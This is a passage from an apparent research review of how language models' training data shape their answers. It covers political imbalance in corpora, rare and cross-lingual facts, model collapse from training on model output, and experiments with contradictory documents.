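Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on 2,923 American news articles that people had already labelled. It found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. It was correct 83% of the time when it called an article left-leaning and 80% of the time when it called one right-leaning. On 145 political documents from OLMo's own training data, it found 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones. Because it missed a larger share of the left-leaning text in both tests, the true imbalance may be larger than the table shows.

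But false alarms could push the ratio either way, and neither test measures them well. About 61% of the news articles were political, compared with 6% of the documents in OLMo 3's pretraining sample. If the classifier wrongly labelled just 1% of that sample's neutral documents as left-leaning, these mistakes would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning total.

A second check looked at the source websites of documents that the classifier had labelled left or right. Among those from a list of 94 news outlets, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning outlets, depending on the corpus. However, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning, so the makeup of the list could account for most of the imbalance.

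### Subjects and wording

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents both discuss the federal government, climate protection and relations with China. Left-leaning documents focus more on the rights of racial and sexual minorities, affordable housing and renewable energy, and right-leaning ones on taxation, Christianity, gun laws and the legal status of abortion. A model could therefore get much of its information about a subject from the side that writes about it most.

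The left and right can use different words for the same subject. The classifier's instructions list typical pairs as clues, with "estate tax", "wealthy elite" and "pro-choice" for the left and "death tax", "job creators" and "pro-life" for the right. Each term frames its subject differently. "Death tax" suggests that the state is penalising people for dying, while "estate tax" draws attention to the wealth they leave behind. Ceron and colleagues do not report how often each term occurs in the corpora.

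*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) had models write policy recommendations and compared the two-word phrases in them with those that Democrats and Republicans use in the US Congress. This comes closer to testing default phrasing than a questionnaire does, though a model could use the phrase "estate tax" and still recommend abolishing the tax.

### Comparing the data with the answers

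To compare corpora with models, Ceron and colleagues used eight policy issues, such as environmental protection, migration and free markets. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each document supported or opposed each policy. The corpus's stance is then

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

In the Pile, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives 748/1,374, or 0.54.

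The models responded to 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. Each statement had six wordings and twelve sets of instructions, and each model answered every combination 30 times at temperature 1, for 2,160 answers per statement. The average of these answers ranges from −1 (always against the policy) to 1 (always for it).

The correlation between the stances in a corpus and those of the model trained on it averaged 0.88. It was 0.92 for OLMo 3's base model and pretraining corpus, 0.96 for the SFT version and its data, and 0.88 for Falcon. Pythia's was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

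The study began with four questions based on earlier research. The table compares what that research suggested with the results.

| Expectation | Result |
|---|---|
| Left-leaning text is more common, as left-leaning answers are | Confirmed in every corpus |
| Pretraining corpora differ in political content | Mostly contradicted: their stances correlate at 0.96 on average, though the strength differs on some issues |
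| Models' stances follow their training data | Confirmed as a correlation, except for Pythia |
| Pretraining sets the stances and post-training refines them | Partly confirmed: the direction stays the same, but the post-training data are more skewed |

### What eight issues can support

A correlation over eight points is imprecise, and Falcon's 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The way the issues are defined also makes a high correlation easy to reach. Supporting the policy is the left-wing position on four issues and the right-wing position on the other four, so any left-leaning corpus or model will tend to have four positive and four negative scores.

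A model could take the left-wing side equally strongly on all eight issues without having learned anything about how opinion varies between them. Based on the published document counts, its correlation would be about 0.90 with the Pile and 0.91 with RefinedWeb, higher than the correlations of the models actually trained on these corpora. A better test would be to score every issue in the same direction, from left to right, and check whether the model leans furthest left where its corpus does.

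The little evidence of this kind is mixed. Most of the corpora and most of the models have their weakest stance on law and order, as the frequency account predicts. But OLMo 3's stance on it stayed weak after DPO, even though its DPO data have a significantly stronger stance on it than most of the other corpora. Pythia has a clear stance on it, although its training corpus, the Pile, does not.

Correlation also doesn't measure how strong the model's stances are relative to the corpus's. If a corpus scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues and a model scored 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation would be perfect, although the model's stances were three times as strong. The 0.88 therefore doesn't measure bias amplification. A base model that matched OLMo 3's pretraining ratio of 1.8 to 1 would take the left-wing side about 64% of the time, so the ratio alone wouldn't explain a model that almost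 always took that side.

The Pile and RefinedWeb have almost identical stances (a correlation of 0.997), so a model that resembles one will also resemble the other. The figure therefore doesn't show that a model learned from its own corpus in particular.

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used more varied questions, asking eight models about 32 US Supreme Court cases. They searched five corpora for documents on each case and had a Llama model rate how far each document supported the court's decision. For two tuned versions of OLMo, the models' answers had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with the ratings of documents in Dolma, their pretraining corpus. These correlations account for 32% to 40% of the variation between cases, a weaker relation than Ceron and colleagues found. The two models' answers had no significant correlation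 with those of Democratic or Republican survey respondents, so a general partisan lean is a less likely explanation.

Most of the other models also correlated significantly with Dolma, whether or not they had trained on it. Xu and colleagues suggest that the corpora have similar leanings. They also warn against ranking correlations by size alone. Llama 3 70B's correlation was 0.53 with a version of its pretraining data and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

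### Before and after post-training

OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as its tuned versions on the eight issues, but less strongly. This seems to conflict with *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), which gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and found that most scored left of centre on most tests. Five base models, from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, did not.

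But 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, and the software that interpreted their answers agreed with a human reader only 56% of the time. Random answers pull a score towards the centre. A model that answers half the questions at random and picks the left-wing answer to 80% of the rest will pick it only 65% of the time overall. Rozado therefore calls the base models' results inconclusive. Ceron and colleagues' base models were also inconsistent, so some of the apparent strengthening after post-training may come from models getting better at answering questions.

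Post-training data could still have their own effect. They contain less political text than pretraining data, but that text is more one-sided. In OLMo 2's SFT sample, 304 documents supported environmental protection and 9 opposed it. Right-leaning text is scarce on some issues in fine-tuning, though not in pretraining, where 2% of a billion documents would be 20 million. However, Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' answers and their post-training data. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that alignment training left the underlying partisan structure intact in the model it examined. If so, a neutral default answer doesn't show that the model has lost a leaning it acquired earlier.

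### Training on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two older models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (which fills in missing words), on six corpora of similar size. The corpora contained left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit.

One study trained language models on left-leaning or right-leaning text and measured the effect with the political compass test, which has 62 statements and gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right). Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. In the most striking case, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts.

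Most changes were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. News moved the economic score more, by 0.90 points against 0.61 for Reddit. More partisan text and more passes through it did not push RoBERTa to the extremes, although Feng and colleagues had thought they might. A model that matches frequencies should instead settle at the mixture of views in its new corpus, and even partisan outlets report some of what the other side says.

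The experiment shows that partisan text can shift a model's answers, just as further training on scripted news shifted answers about China. It does not show how much of an ordinary model's leaning comes from the balance of its original corpus. The test is also crude, since its statements are vaguely worded and mostly concern Western debates.

The closest later work, *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), is a follow-up rather than an exact replication. It measured opinion on 15 topics in C4, compared it with models' answers, and tested the effect of fine-tuning. It concludes that political bias in web text can carry over into models' output. Rozado had already moved models to chosen political positions by fine-tuning them on modest amounts of partisan text.

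### What "left-leaning" means

*From Data to Model in Bias* found strong progressive leanings in C4 on subjects such as abortion and gender equality but a fairly even balance on economic ones. Ceron and colleagues found that documents opposing free-market policies outnumbered those supporting them by almost three to one in RefinedWeb, another corpus of web pages. The two studies used different corpora and defined economic topics differently, and a single left–right ratio doesn't show either difference.

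The ratio also depends on American definitions of left and right. Ceron and colleagues' classifier equated left with Democratic and progressive views and right with Republican and conservative ones. An article defending public healthcare might count as left-leaning by these definitions, although many European conservatives would agree with it.

In post-training data, the label may also reflect refusals. One group of political documents in these data has "request", "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful" among its most typical words. These look like examples of an assistant declining to insult a group of people. A classifier could reasonably label such a refusal as support for minority rights, but the developer may have included it only to prevent abuse. Such examples could account for some of the 6-to-1 ratio in OLMo 3's SFT data.

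Measures of models' answers have similar problems. Most of the chat models that Rozado found to be left of centre scored as centrist on one of his 11 tests. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses role-play over several turns, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). The eighth, Grok, averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero.

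A model's political stance can also change with the language of the prompt, which a count of English documents cannot explain. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that answers leaned left in a German election setting, and that how strongly they did so depended on the prompt's language. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) covered 60 American and Chinese issues and found that prompt language mattered most on Chinese issues, while the country where the model was developed better predicted differences on American governance and foreign policy.

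### Who publishes and what gets collected

A corpus could contain more left-leaning text because left-leaning writers publish more online, or because developers collect and keep more of what they publish. *AboutMe* (2024) examined common quality filters, several of which favour pages that resemble Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users link to. Such filters could favour the people who write in that style, even though they don't select for political views.

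The counts provide little evidence that filtering creates the imbalance. Ceron and colleagues describe the Pile and RefinedWeb as the least curated of their pretraining corpora, and both have a higher ratio of left to right than OLMo 3's corpus. Differences in the corpora's age and sources could also explain this. To isolate the effect of filtering, researchers would have to count the documents in a single web crawl before and after each filter.

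Publishers' restrictions on crawlers probably reduce the left-leaning majority. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that websites with left-leaning audiences were more likely to block OpenAI's crawler than those with right-leaning audiences. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a file of instructions for crawlers barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If crawlers obey these instructions, future corpora may contain less left-leaning news and a larger share of unreliable text.

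## Rare facts and views missing from the data

When a news site blocks crawlers, researchers can still read its articles to see what a corpus lacks. Other gaps are harder to assess. A fact may appear in only a few documents. A view may be common in one language and absent from another, or people may hold it without writing much about it. Researchers have measured rare facts well and differences between languages less well, and they know very little about views that people rarely write down.

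### Facts with few supporting documents

Training favours repeated passages over rare facts, because learning a rare fact does little to reduce the loss. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that learning a generic answer is often an easier way to reduce it. For example, "peasant" is a fairly safe guess at the occupation of a little-known person born in eighteenth-century France. The model's default then comes from a related subject, as the scarcity explanation predicts.

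Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect in models of that period. They indexed several training corpora with software that recognises the names of people, places and things. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The counts are rough. Of 300 such documents they read, 33% contained the answer, another 27% contained something relevant, and the rest contained neither.

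On a set of trivia questions, BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% correctly when ten training documents mentioned both the name in the question and the name in the answer, such as Dante and Florence. Accuracy rose to over 55% when there were 10,000 such documents, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. Counts of documents that mention only one of the names predicted accuracy less well, and they did not predict it at all for questions whose two names appeared together fewer than five times. Accuracy therefore seems to depend more on how often the two names appear together than on how well known either one is.

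Questions about obscure things might simply be harder, although Kandpal and colleagues argue otherwise because human raters were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the raters could see the relevant text, so their accuracy shows only that the questions are easy to answer from a source.

Retraining provides stronger evidence. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the web corpus C4. They grouped questions by how many relevant documents the corpus contained and sampled 100 from each group. They then deleted every document relevant to the sampled questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained the model again on the rest. Both versions did badly on questions that originally had few relevant documents, but the second did much worse than the first on questions that had many, which suggests that the deleted documents had helped the first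 version answer them. However, the second version also trained for 30% fewer steps, which could have lowered its accuracy on all questions. Training a third model on a random 70% of the corpus would show how much of the drop came from the shorter training.

Collecting more web text may not fill such gaps. The number of documents relevant to each question had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 across five corpora, so a fact that is rare in one corpus is usually rare in the others. Accuracy on rare facts improved with model size, but slowly. By extrapolation, BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times its actual size, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. An extrapolation that long is better evidence of how slow the improvement was than of how any later model would perform. Giving models a relevant Wikipedia paragraph helped far more, especially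 on the rarest facts, so they could evidently use facts they had failed to learn.

### When English fills the gap

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, extended the counting to 12 languages. They tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts, each translated into every language, and counted the Dolma documents in which a fact's subject and object appear together. After training on 1.7 trillion tokens, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled a fact correctly. The correlation was already strong after about 125 billion tokens.

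Frequency predicts what share of a group of similarly common facts a model will recall better than it predicts whether the model will recall a particular fact. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the frequency cutoff that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. The cutoff classified 60% of the Spanish facts and 84% of the Greek ones correctly. In English it was right for 82%, but the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting recall every time would have been nearly as accurate.

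The model still recalled many facts below the threshold, from 134 in French to 384 in Catalan. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English. The model's internal representations of the English and non-English versions were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong. Transfer was most common when the answer was a name, such as that of a continent, religion or manufacturer. It covered more kinds of fact in languages that use the Latin alphabet, where a name such as the Catalan "Bulgària" is easy to connect with the English "Bulgaria".

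Some of these successes may be guesses, because there are only a few continents and major religions to choose from. Document counts are also less reliable for languages that share an alphabet. A search for "France" and "Paris" finds English documents as well as French ones, so the French count is too high.

When knowledge does transfer between languages, a model can answer questions in a language that has few documents on the subject. But it may then describe the subject as English-language sources do. This matters little for a fact like the name of a capital city, but accounts of a war or a national leader can differ a great deal between languages.

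### Counting claims instead of words

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested which accounts models give by asking 27 models about 155 topics, including historical events and public figures from 12 countries. They used the same 200 prompts for each topic, such as a request for an essay, and collected 1.7 million responses. The models answered both from memory and using retrieved web pages.

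The researchers then used a language model to split the responses into about 70 million separate claims. Another model grouped claims that imply each other, so that "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" count as one. If pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, the variety of claims is

D = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat, can also measure the variety of claims. Four equally common claims give a diversity of 4. If one claim makes up 85% of the total and the other three make up 5% each, the diversity falls to about 1.8. The measure can therefore detect a dominant account even when alternatives occasionally appear.

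Sample size can distort the comparison because a varied source keeps producing new claims long after a repetitive one has stopped. Wright and colleagues used the number of claims that appeared only once or twice to estimate how much of each source's range they had sampled. They then trimmed the models' samples to the same estimated coverage.

Newer Llama, Gemma and OpenAI models generally produced more varied claims than older ones from the same developer, but newer Qwen models did not. The largest improvements came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 had the highest average diversity score, 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 Google results for each topic. Retrieved web pages raised the models' diversity scores by an average of 657, from about 940.

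Some scholars warn of "knowledge collapse", in which people who rely on AI come to share an ever narrower range of ideas. In three of the four model families, newer models produced a wider range of ideas than older ones, at least on well-documented topics. This contradicts a simple version of knowledge collapse, in which each new model produces a narrower range because it learns from a web with more AI-written text. The results do not show what caused the increase, since newer models also differ in their data, size and post-training.

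The increase is also compatible with the loss of variety in post-training, because the prompts differed in wording and in the kind of text they requested. A model could make many different claims across 200 prompts and still respond nearly the same way each time it is given the same prompt.

More varied claims aren't necessarily better. Wright and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true, so an invented claim raises the variety score as much as a neglected fact does. They found that small models produced more varied claims than large ones, and suggest this is because large models memorise more and so have a narrower range of likely answers. But small models may also make more mistakes, which would raise their scores too.

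### Whose account a model gives

Wright and colleagues tested whose knowledge the models reflected by matching the models' claims about eight countries to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the claims covered significantly more of the variety in the English articles than in the local-language ones. Coverage of the local-language articles was not significantly greater for any country.

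All the prompts were in English, so the result describes what an English-speaking user would see. Prompts in the local language might produce more local claims, much as prompts in Chinese produced more favourable answers about China. The choice of topics may also have favoured English, since each topic needed a reasonably well-developed article on English Wikipedia, and a longer article offers more claims to match.

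Retrieval increased the variety of claims most for general topics and for countries such as the United States, India and France. This increase correlated at 0.73 with the variety in the search results. The researchers ran their searches from the United States, so they may have missed local sources. Retrieval can make up for sparse training data only if the search engine finds the missing information.

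Overall variety can therefore increase while local accounts remain scarce. If a new model adds ten claims from English sources about an Ethiopian emperor and none from Amharic ones, its diversity score goes up, but a reader learns nothing more about how Ethiopians describe him.

### Answers a model has but seldom gives

A model may not know a rare answer, or it may know the answer but seldom give it. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, propose a way to distinguish these cases. They define epistemic diversity as the share of a question's valid answers that a model provides. They treat it as a capability separate from varied wording, so ten paraphrases of one proof count as one answer.

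Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes has at least 200 known proofs. In a test of several leading models, every model used Euclid's own proof in all ten attempts. In a second test, ten models named or wrote about a well-known member of one of six professions, such as physicists or poets. Together, the models covered 2% to 24% of the people on Wikipedia's list for each profession, and Einstein was especially common among the physicists. Part of this narrowness is reasonable, because the prompts asked for someone well known and the lists include many people who are not.

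Kirsten and colleagues call the answers a model gives under ordinary prompting its accessible diversity. To estimate its latent diversity, they repeated the request up to 100 times, each time excluding everyone the model had already named. In the most extreme case, ordinary prompting produced about 1% as many valid answers as this procedure. Asking for a different person in follow-up messages worked nearly as well over ten answers, while raising the temperature helped little.

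Scarcity is a poor explanation for a model's default answer if the model readily gives valid alternatives once a user rules that answer out. The models had alternatives for many of the names. But in this kind of test, 71% of the names from one small model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, were invalid, and it once gave Aristotle as a well-known woman philosopher. A lack of knowledge better explains such errors, though it may be due as much to the model's size as to its training text.

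### Views that no count can find

Even this procedure needs a list of valid answers that someone has already written down. Wikipedia's article on Euclid's theorem gives 12 proofs, far fewer than the 200 in the mathematical literature. Kirsten and colleagues note that measuring coverage against an incomplete list overstates the share of all valid answers covered. For political or cultural views, there may be no fuller literature to use in correcting the list.

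The studies of rare facts also leave out topics with the least coverage. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with no matching document, because a count of zero usually meant that their software had misidentified a name. The study of claims excluded obscure topics by requiring a good English Wikipedia article for each one. These precautions were sensible, but they mean that the results provide little evidence about material that is absent rather than rare.

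Badhe and colleagues point out that people seldom document some kinds of practical knowledge, and that the historical records of some regions went online late or only in part. Censorship creates the same kind of gap in a corpus. To study such gaps, researchers would have to collect the missing views independently, such as through interviews or recordings, and then test whether a model can describe them. As with political criticism, a model's refusal to answer would not show that the text was missing from its training data.

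### How rare material disappears

Rare material can also disappear from training data if models train on the output of earlier models. Researchers call the resulting deterioration model collapse. Chance alone can cause its early stages, even without any preference for common material.

Suppose a word makes up a share π of a text, and a model that has learned the word frequencies perfectly writes a new text of n words. The probability that the word never appears in the new text is (1 − π)ⁿ. In a text of 30,000 words, a word that occurs once in every 1,000 words is practically certain to appear, but a word that occurs once in every 30,000 has a 37% chance of being left out. A second model trained only on the new text has no example of a missing word and will almost never produce it. Other rare words can be lost in the same way when the second model writes a text to train a third, so more of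 them disappear with each generation.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, ran this process for 12 generations, starting from 30,000 words and punctuation marks of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The models were very simple, predicting each word from the two before it. In some runs, part of each generation's training text came fresh from the book. The table compares the number of rare words at the end with the original number, and shows how much the models' perplexity on Darwin's own text had grown.

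| Training text for each generation | Rare words remaining | Growth in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Model output only | 20% | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All earlier text kept | 100% | 1.3 times |

The 100% figure is almost automatic because the original text stays in the training data. The other figures for rare words closely match a calculation based on random sampling alone, so chance can explain the loss in these simple models.

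Le also tested recall of facts, using a small pretrained language model and 2,000 invented people who each lived in a particular city. With 30% fresh text in each generation, the model named the right city for 19% of the people, compared with 55% when all the text was fresh. Accuracy rose to 65% when each generation continued training from the previous one's parameters and so kept what it had learned. But when 40% of the people moved between generations, these models gave an outdated city for 21% of them, compared with 8% for models that started again from the original pretrained version.

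Filtering can greatly speed up the loss of rare words. Le kept only the half of each generation's output to which the model assigned the highest probability, and after ten generations 5% of the rare words remained. When the half was chosen at random, 57% remained. Developers who use a model's own probabilities to select good text could therefore remove unusual material much faster than random selection would.

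### Replacing human text or adding to it

How much training on model output harms real models depends mainly on whether developers replace human text with it or add it to human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two by training series of small language models on simple children's stories. The loss on held-out stories rose from one model to the next when each model's output replaced the previous stories, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to them. The loss still rose, though more slowly, when a growing collection consisted only of model output, so the larger amount of data does not fully explain the difference.

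GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, which stood in for human text. Keeping the source that the models are supposed to match seems to be what matters.

A simplified case, linear regression, shows why. If each round replaces the data, it adds about the same amount of error as the last, and the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only one part in i of the total at round i, and the squared error it adds is proportional to 1/i². The sum

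1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds about 1.65, however many rounds there are, so the total error stays bounded.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude that the most alarming forecasts of model collapse unrealistically assume that developers delete their old data. They found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in average error to the disappearance of rare data. One influential paper distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output no longer resembles the original data. Researchers using different definitions can disagree about whether the same results show collapse.

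Schaeffer and colleagues consider the loss of rare data a real threat. A stable average can hide this loss, because rare cases contribute little to the average. In an experiment with generated faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the faces deteriorated much more slowly when generated images were added to the earlier training data instead of replacing it, but the faces still lost minor details such as glasses.

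Accumulating model output alongside human documents also reduces the human documents' share of the data, even though their number stays the same. Model output can therefore dilute a minority view much as a large number of official articles can. If 200,000 of a million human documents express the view and models add nine million documents that do not, its share falls from 20% to 2%.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the harm would be greatest for communities with little text online. A modest amount of generated text can overwhelm a small language's human writing, and filters meant to remove it may also discard genuine but unusual usage. Collecting new human text is expensive, so developers may fill the gap with more generated text. Jarvis and colleagues base this argument on existing research and did not test it experimentally.

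The growth of human text also depends on people continuing to write about what they discover themselves. In a mathematical model by Le, people can either discover a fact with some effort or ask an AI model with almost none, and what they write trains the next AI model. If the effort of discovery equals 30% of the value of a correct answer for everyone, the AI model settles at 70% accuracy, where asking and discovering are equally worthwhile. Le did not test this prediction with real users.

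### Several models in place of one

The experiments described so far each retrained a single model, whereas the web contains the output of many. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models over ten rounds of training. Here "epistemic diversity" means the number of distinct models, not the variety of their claims. The researchers gave each group the same amount of Wikipedia text, divided among its models. After every round, they pooled and shuffled the group's output, then divided it equally among the models for the next round.

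At first, a single model trained on all the text predicted the original Wikipedia text best, but it deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, the group of four had the best average performance. The group of 16 started badly but improved with time, and with larger models of 350 million parameters, it did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in each round helped the single model most, but larger groups still gained an advantage over time.

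Hodel and West suggest that one model's output can be informative to another that has learned from different text. But each member of a large group also trained on less generated text, which could have slowed the damage. Follow-up tests indicate that this does not fully explain the slower damage. The main experiment also replaced all the training text in every round, the condition that most favours collapse. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted ordinary Wikipedia text, so the results do not show whether rare facts or minority views survived better in the larger groups.

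## Contradictory documents: does the commoner claim win?

When documents disagree, a model that matches frequencies should give each claim a probability equal to its share of the documents. Existing corpora are a poor way to test whether models do this, because the more common claim is often also true or better written. Some researchers have therefore written contradictory documents themselves, so they can change one property at a time.

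### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematical text in which each of 5,000 problems appears once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The two solutions have the same format, so neither frequency nor style favours the correct one.

In one corpus, the errors were random, so a step that should give 2x + 15 might give 2x + 11. In another, they followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. A model can learn such a rule much as it learns the true one, but it can't predict a random error from the problem.

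The obvious test is pair accuracy, the share of problems for which a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to a particular wrong one. Krestnikov points out that a model can do well on this test without preferring the truth. Suppose it has learned only that half of all solutions are correct and that an error can take N forms. It then assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.5/N to each wrong one. With 12 forms, the average in the random corpus, each wrong solution gets about 0.04, so the correct one is more probable in every pair.

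Krestnikov's alternative adds up the probability of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)]

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the error takes. The table gives the results for four model sizes. The last column covers only problems whose solutions are equally long, because shorter solutions tend to get more probability.

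| Parameters | Random errors, pair accuracy | Random errors, share | Consistent false rule, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

Pair accuracy suggests a strong preference for the truth at every size, but the share shows only a modest preference, and only in the largest model. Very small models spread probability over solutions they have never seen, so the smaller models' low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. In a related test, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained on no errors scored 64%, when it should have scored 100%. In a second corpus, where each text gave either a right or a wrong solution, the preference appeared from 12 million parameters upwards and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

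The consistent false rule did as well as the truth at every size. Krestnikov found the same contrast in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, which solved problems they had not seen in training. The correct solution's share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against a consistent false rule.

Errors can also vary from problem to problem and still be predictable. In one of Krestnikov's corpora, a digit in the problem determined which of ten wrong amounts to add to the answer. The correct share then fell to between 43% and 45% in the larger models. These models may have shifted towards the false system or just been less sure of their arithmetic, and the data don't show which. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer that the rule selected.

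Krestnikov has no explanation for one result that does not fit the pattern. When the false rule added a fixed amount to the first multiplication and left the remaining steps correct, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6%, even though the error was perfectly consistent.

The study's title refers to the idea that training favours true answers because a compact set of rules generates them, so they take less capacity to store. An earlier version of the study supported this with corpora that mixed several false rules. Going from one false rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, but Krestnikov later calculated the share and found it had barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Pair accuracy rose because the wrong answers were split into more forms, and Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim.

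### When the wrong answer is more common

Frequency mattered a great deal when the errors were consistent. When 60% of the solutions used the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% used it, the model did so in 90% of pairs. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because the error has only one form. These figures don't show that the model exaggerated the majority, because they count how often the false solution won, and a model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would prefer the more common solution in every pair.

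Random errors were less effective even when they were the majority. When each problem appeared with one correct solution and four different wrong ones, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 36% of the probability, although correct solutions made up 20% of the text. Among solutions of equal length, the figure was 31%.

Splitting the errors also affects the answers a user would see. Krestnikov trained models on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, then had them solve problems with greedy decoding. The 12-million-parameter model was right 47% of the time after training on random errors and 32% after training on a consistent wrong rule, though its share showed no preference for the truth in either case. Greedy decoding picks the most probable continuation, and if the wrong answers differ from one another, a correct answer can be the most probable with less than half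 of the total probability.

### From equations to encyclopedia text

Krestnikov repeated the comparison on 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia, half of them altered. One version replaced each name with a random name of the same type. The other replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on the consistent version preferred the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so the false but consistent paragraphs did at least as well as the real ones.

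The random version gave 70% to 72%, but this is weak evidence that the model favors truth. A typical paragraph has eight names to replace, so the number of possible false paragraphs is enormous, and a frequency matcher would win nearly every comparison. Adding up the probabilities of the alternatives doesn't work either. Even paragraphs with a single name had about 2,800 alternatives, and a model trained on unaltered text gave the correct name only 5.6% of the total probability.

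Only the finding about consistent errors therefore extends beyond mathematics. The truth may have had an advantage over random errors partly because a model can learn to calculate the answer to an equation. It cannot calculate whether a strike was justified, so there is even less reason to expect it to favour the better-supported view when documents disagree.

### Many wordings against one

The measurement problem also affects framings, because people can express the same view in many ways. Suppose that 70% of the documents on a strike support it, in ten equally common wordings, and 30% oppose it in one fixed wording. A model that matches these frequencies gives each supportive wording a probability of 7% and the opposing wording 30%. The most likely wording then expresses the minority view, as with the stock opening in the earlier strike example. The same would happen with only three supportive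 wordings, each at about 23%.

If the eleven sentences begin with different words, the majority view appears less often at lower temperatures:

| Decoding | Answers that express the majority view |
|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 70% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.7 | 56% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 35% |
| Greedy | 0% |

The result changes if the ten supportive sentences all start with the same word and the opposing sentence doesn't. That word has a probability of 70%, so greedy decoding picks it and produces the majority view. Preference training could still favour the fixed wording, because the typicality bias that Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed applies to whole answers. With their exponent γ at 4, the majority view would fall to about 3% of answers.

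This gives an advantage to any group that phrases its message uniformly, as China's scripted news does. It also prevents researchers from finding out which view a model is more likely to express by comparing one sentence for each side. In the example, the opposing sentence is more than four times as probable as any supportive one, although the model has only copied the balance of views in its data. Researchers can't list every wording of a political view, but they can sample many answers at temperature 1 and classify each by the view it expresses.

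### Two biographies of one person

Krestnikov's experiments measure how a model divides its probability between contradictory claims. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for where in the network the conflict occurs. They wrote Wikipedia-style biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, attended the University of Ukopnwm in one and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. They then continued pretraining four models of 1.2 billion to 4 billion parameters on these biographies.

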